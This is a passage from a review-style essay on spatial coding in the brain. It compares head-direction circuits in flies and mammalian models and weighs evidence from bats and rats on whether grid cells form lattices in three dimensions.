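The ring shape alone would be weak evidence of a shared code. Heading is a circular variable, so the activity patterns of any code that distinguishes all headings and changes smoothly must form a loop. But many mechanisms could produce such a loop. A circuit could keep a running total of turns (350°, 360°, 370° and so on) and convert it into a heading only at the output. Or it could work out the heading from landmarks at each moment. A network might also use units with five peaks around the circle, as some of the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues did. The similarity between the fly and the model for mammals goes well beyond the loop, because both have a single bump of activity that turning moves in the same way.

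Theorists published their model long before anyone had made these recordings, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit the fly. The trained grid networks lack this advantage. Independent evolution seems more likely than shared ancestry because the structures are so different, though a distant common ancestor might have had a simple orientation circuit that both lineages elaborated.

It is less clear how far this finding extends to other spatial codes. Heading is one-dimensional and circular, so a circuit can cover its whole range. These properties leave few good solutions for neurons that can't fire at negative rates and must hold a value without external input. There are many more good ways to encode position on an open floor. Desert ants return home by path integration, but nobody seems to have reported a grid-cell lattice in any insect. An animal that only has to find its way back can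 store two numbers, the distance and direction to its nest. The fly evidence supports convergence on a mechanism when the problem is tightly constrained, but it gives little reason to expect the same convergence on grid cells.

### Grid cells in three dimensions

A hexagonal lattice may be the best code for a flat surface. Most normative theories, which derive a code from what it is good for, predict that the best code for a volume is also a regular lattice. Equal circles cover about 91% of a plane in a hexagonal arrangement and 79% in a square one. Equal balls fill at most 74% of a volume, which they do when hexagonal layers are stacked like oranges, with each ball in a hollow of the layer below. *A Plane-Dependent Model of 3D Grid Cells* explains that this makes such a stack the natural prediction for grid cells. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* describes several models that treated the lattice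 on the floor as a slice through a lattice that fills the room.

The layers can stack in two simple ways. In the face-centred cubic lattice, the arrangement repeats every three layers, and in hexagonal close packing it repeats every two. In both, the distance between layers is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, times the distance between neighbouring fields. A cell with fields 1 m apart would have layers 82 cm apart, so a room of normal height would contain about three layers.

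In *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2021) looked for these lattices in four Egyptian fruit bats. The bats flew around a room of 5.8 by 4.6 by 2.7 m to collect food at different heights, covering an average of 1.7 km per session. Of 125 suitable cells, 66 had at least ten firing fields. The researchers compared each cell's fields with about three million versions of the two lattices, which varied in position, rotation and spacing. Three cells, the number expected by chance, fitted the face-centred cubic lattice significantly better than shuffled data did, and none fitted the other lattice. The angles between neighbouring fields did not cluster around any value, which is evidence against square and other lattices too.

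The distances between neighbouring fields were more regular. Ginosar and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a cell's fields have neighbours at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 m, the mean is 1 m and the coefficient is about 0.16. Between 14 and 20 of the 66 cells (21% to 30%), depending on the shuffling method, had significantly more regular distances than expected by chance. The team calls these 3D grid cells, but regularity varied continuously across all 66 cells, so they are not a separate population. The bats were too tired after flying to crawl long enough on a flat surface, so nobody knows whether these cells would have formed lattices there.

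Grieves, Jedidi-Ayoub and colleagues (2021), in *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats*, recorded the same grid cells on a flat floor, then in a climbing frame about 1 m high, then on the floor again. Their main analysis covers 47 cells from seven rats, all with stable grids in both floor sessions. In the frame, these cells still had stable firing fields, but the fields were larger and further apart, and their arrangement was no more regular than chance. A cell's spacing on the floor didn't predict its spacing in the frame, so the grouping of cells into modules by spacing was also lost. In 12.8% of the cells, all from two rats, the fields did form a regular pattern of vertical columns, arranged hexagonally when seen from above.

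The cells averaged only about three fields each in the frame, which makes a lattice hard to detect, although the researchers' tests detected simulated lattices. Grieves and colleagues attribute the difference from bats mainly to movement. A bat can fly in any direction, while a rat has to follow the bars and prefers to move horizontally. The rats may also have been worse at measuring distance climbed than distance walked.

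| | Flying bats | Climbing rats |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the main analysis | 66 with at least ten fields | 47 with stable grids on the floor |
| Regular lattice through the volume | No more often than chance | None found |
| Regular distance between neighbours | 21% to 30% of cells | No more than chance |
| Other pattern | None | Hexagonal columns in 12.8% of cells |

Ginosar and colleagues offer a model in which the same rule produces hexagons on a floor and disorder in a room. They treat a cell's fields as particles that repel each other at short range and attract each other at long range. The energy of two fields at distance $r$ is

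$$E(r)=4\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{12}-\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{6}\right]$$

With $r_0$ = 1 m, the energy is lowest, at −1, when the fields are 1.12 m apart. It rises to about 6.6 at 0.9 m but only to −0.3 at 1.5 m, so placing fields too close together raises the energy far more than placing them too far apart. With some random noise, fields in a simulated flat room settle into a hexagonal lattice. As the room gets taller, they lose the lattice at about the height where a second layer of fields fits, but they keep a typical spacing. The researchers chose $r_0$ and the noise to match each cell's spacing and regularity, so the model's success with those is expected, but they didn't build in the hexagons. The model doesn't explain how neurons could make fields attract or repel each other, but it predicts that cells with closely spaced fields will lose their hexagonal pattern in very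 large flat arenas.

Both teams conclude that a regular lattice may not be essential to what grid cells do. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* also suggests that regular grids in small laboratory spaces may be a side effect of the process that creates separate fields. If so, the pattern whose purpose modelers have spent years trying to explain has no purpose. But neither experiment tested path integration. The rats had large visual cues on the walls and the bats flew in dim light, so both could have known their position without adding up their movements. A lattice might still be necessary for path integration in three dimensions, since these animals might not have been relying on path integration.

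### A flat code in a room

A preprint, *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* (Qi and Yartsev, 2026), calls into question whether bats lose the lattice. Qi and Yartsev made large-scale recordings from bats foraging in flight and found that individual flight paths lie close to a plane, both in the laboratory and in the wild. On that plane, a hexagonal lattice described the firing of single grid cells well, and groups of cells from the same module showed signs of a torus.

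*Grid cells on steeply sloping terrain* had already used rats on a slope to distinguish a lattice that fills the volume from one that lies only on the surface, and favoured the flat one. A flat code would also explain why the theories failed. Those theories give the best code for an animal that moves freely through a volume, but an animal that moves along one plane at a time can reuse its code for the floor.

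It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with the earlier recordings. If every plane of flight had its own lattice, combining many flights in one map would scatter the fields irregularly through the room. But Ginosar and colleagues' maps from odd and even minutes agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.84, and individual fields included flights in various directions, so the fields stayed at fixed points in the room. Perhaps the planes are fixed relative to one another, or the bats used a small number of planes repeatedly. Analysing the older data separately for each plane of flight could help to decide between these explanations.

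### Distortions as corrections

Lattices can also lose their regularity on a flat floor. Krupic and colleagues reported in 2015 that grids become distorted in trapezoidal enclosures, and Boccara and colleagues reported in 2019 that grid fields shift towards places where rats have learned to find food. A supporter of a common code could reply that the underlying code is still regular, and that the brain distorts it to correct for conflicts between landmarks and its estimate of the animal's movements.

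The 12-position track shows how this would work. Unit A0 normally fires at positions 0, 3, 6 and 9. Suppose the animal has learned that a landmark stands at position 6, and the experimenter moves it to position 5. When the animal reaches the landmark, its estimate of its position jumps from 4 to 6 and stays one step ahead from then on. A0 now fires at 0, 3, 5, 8 and 11. The gaps on the track are 3, 2, 3 and 3, but A0 still fires at every third position in the animal's estimate.

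If this explanation is right, all the units of the module must shift at the same place and by the same amount, so A1 has to move from 7 to 6 and from 10 to 9. Independently moving fields would not shift together in this way. The wagon-wheel recordings by Gardner and colleagues support the prediction, because the rate maps became irregular while most cells kept their places on the torus. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* describes something similar in mice. During a task that required the mice to navigate by tracking their own movements, the whole grid pattern shifted to anchor to an object that mattered for the task. The direction the cells represented also drifted, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would set off for home. So the grid was unstable relative to the room but still seemed to follow the animal's own estimate.

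Corrections explain the shift towards food less convincingly. A rat can use a wall to correct its estimate of its position, but it can use food this way only if it treats the food as a landmark. The shift may instead help represent important places in more detail, in which case the irregularity has a purpose of its own.

The explanation also has to hold in three dimensions. Ginosar and colleagues tested whether their bats' fields were a stretched, slanted or bulging version of a regular lattice by mathematically reversing such distortions, and found no hidden lattice. That rules out simple distortions of a lattice that fills the room, but not a flat code that changes its orientation between flights. They recorded 125 cells over 61 sessions, or about two per session, which is far too few to look for a torus. Without recordings of many cells at once, almost any irregular map could be explained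 as a regular code plus enough corrections. The climbing frame would allow a stricter test. If two cells that fire together on the floor also fire together in the frame, wherever their fields are, the code is intact and only its relation to the room has changed. If they fire independently in the frame, the rat has a different code when it climbs.
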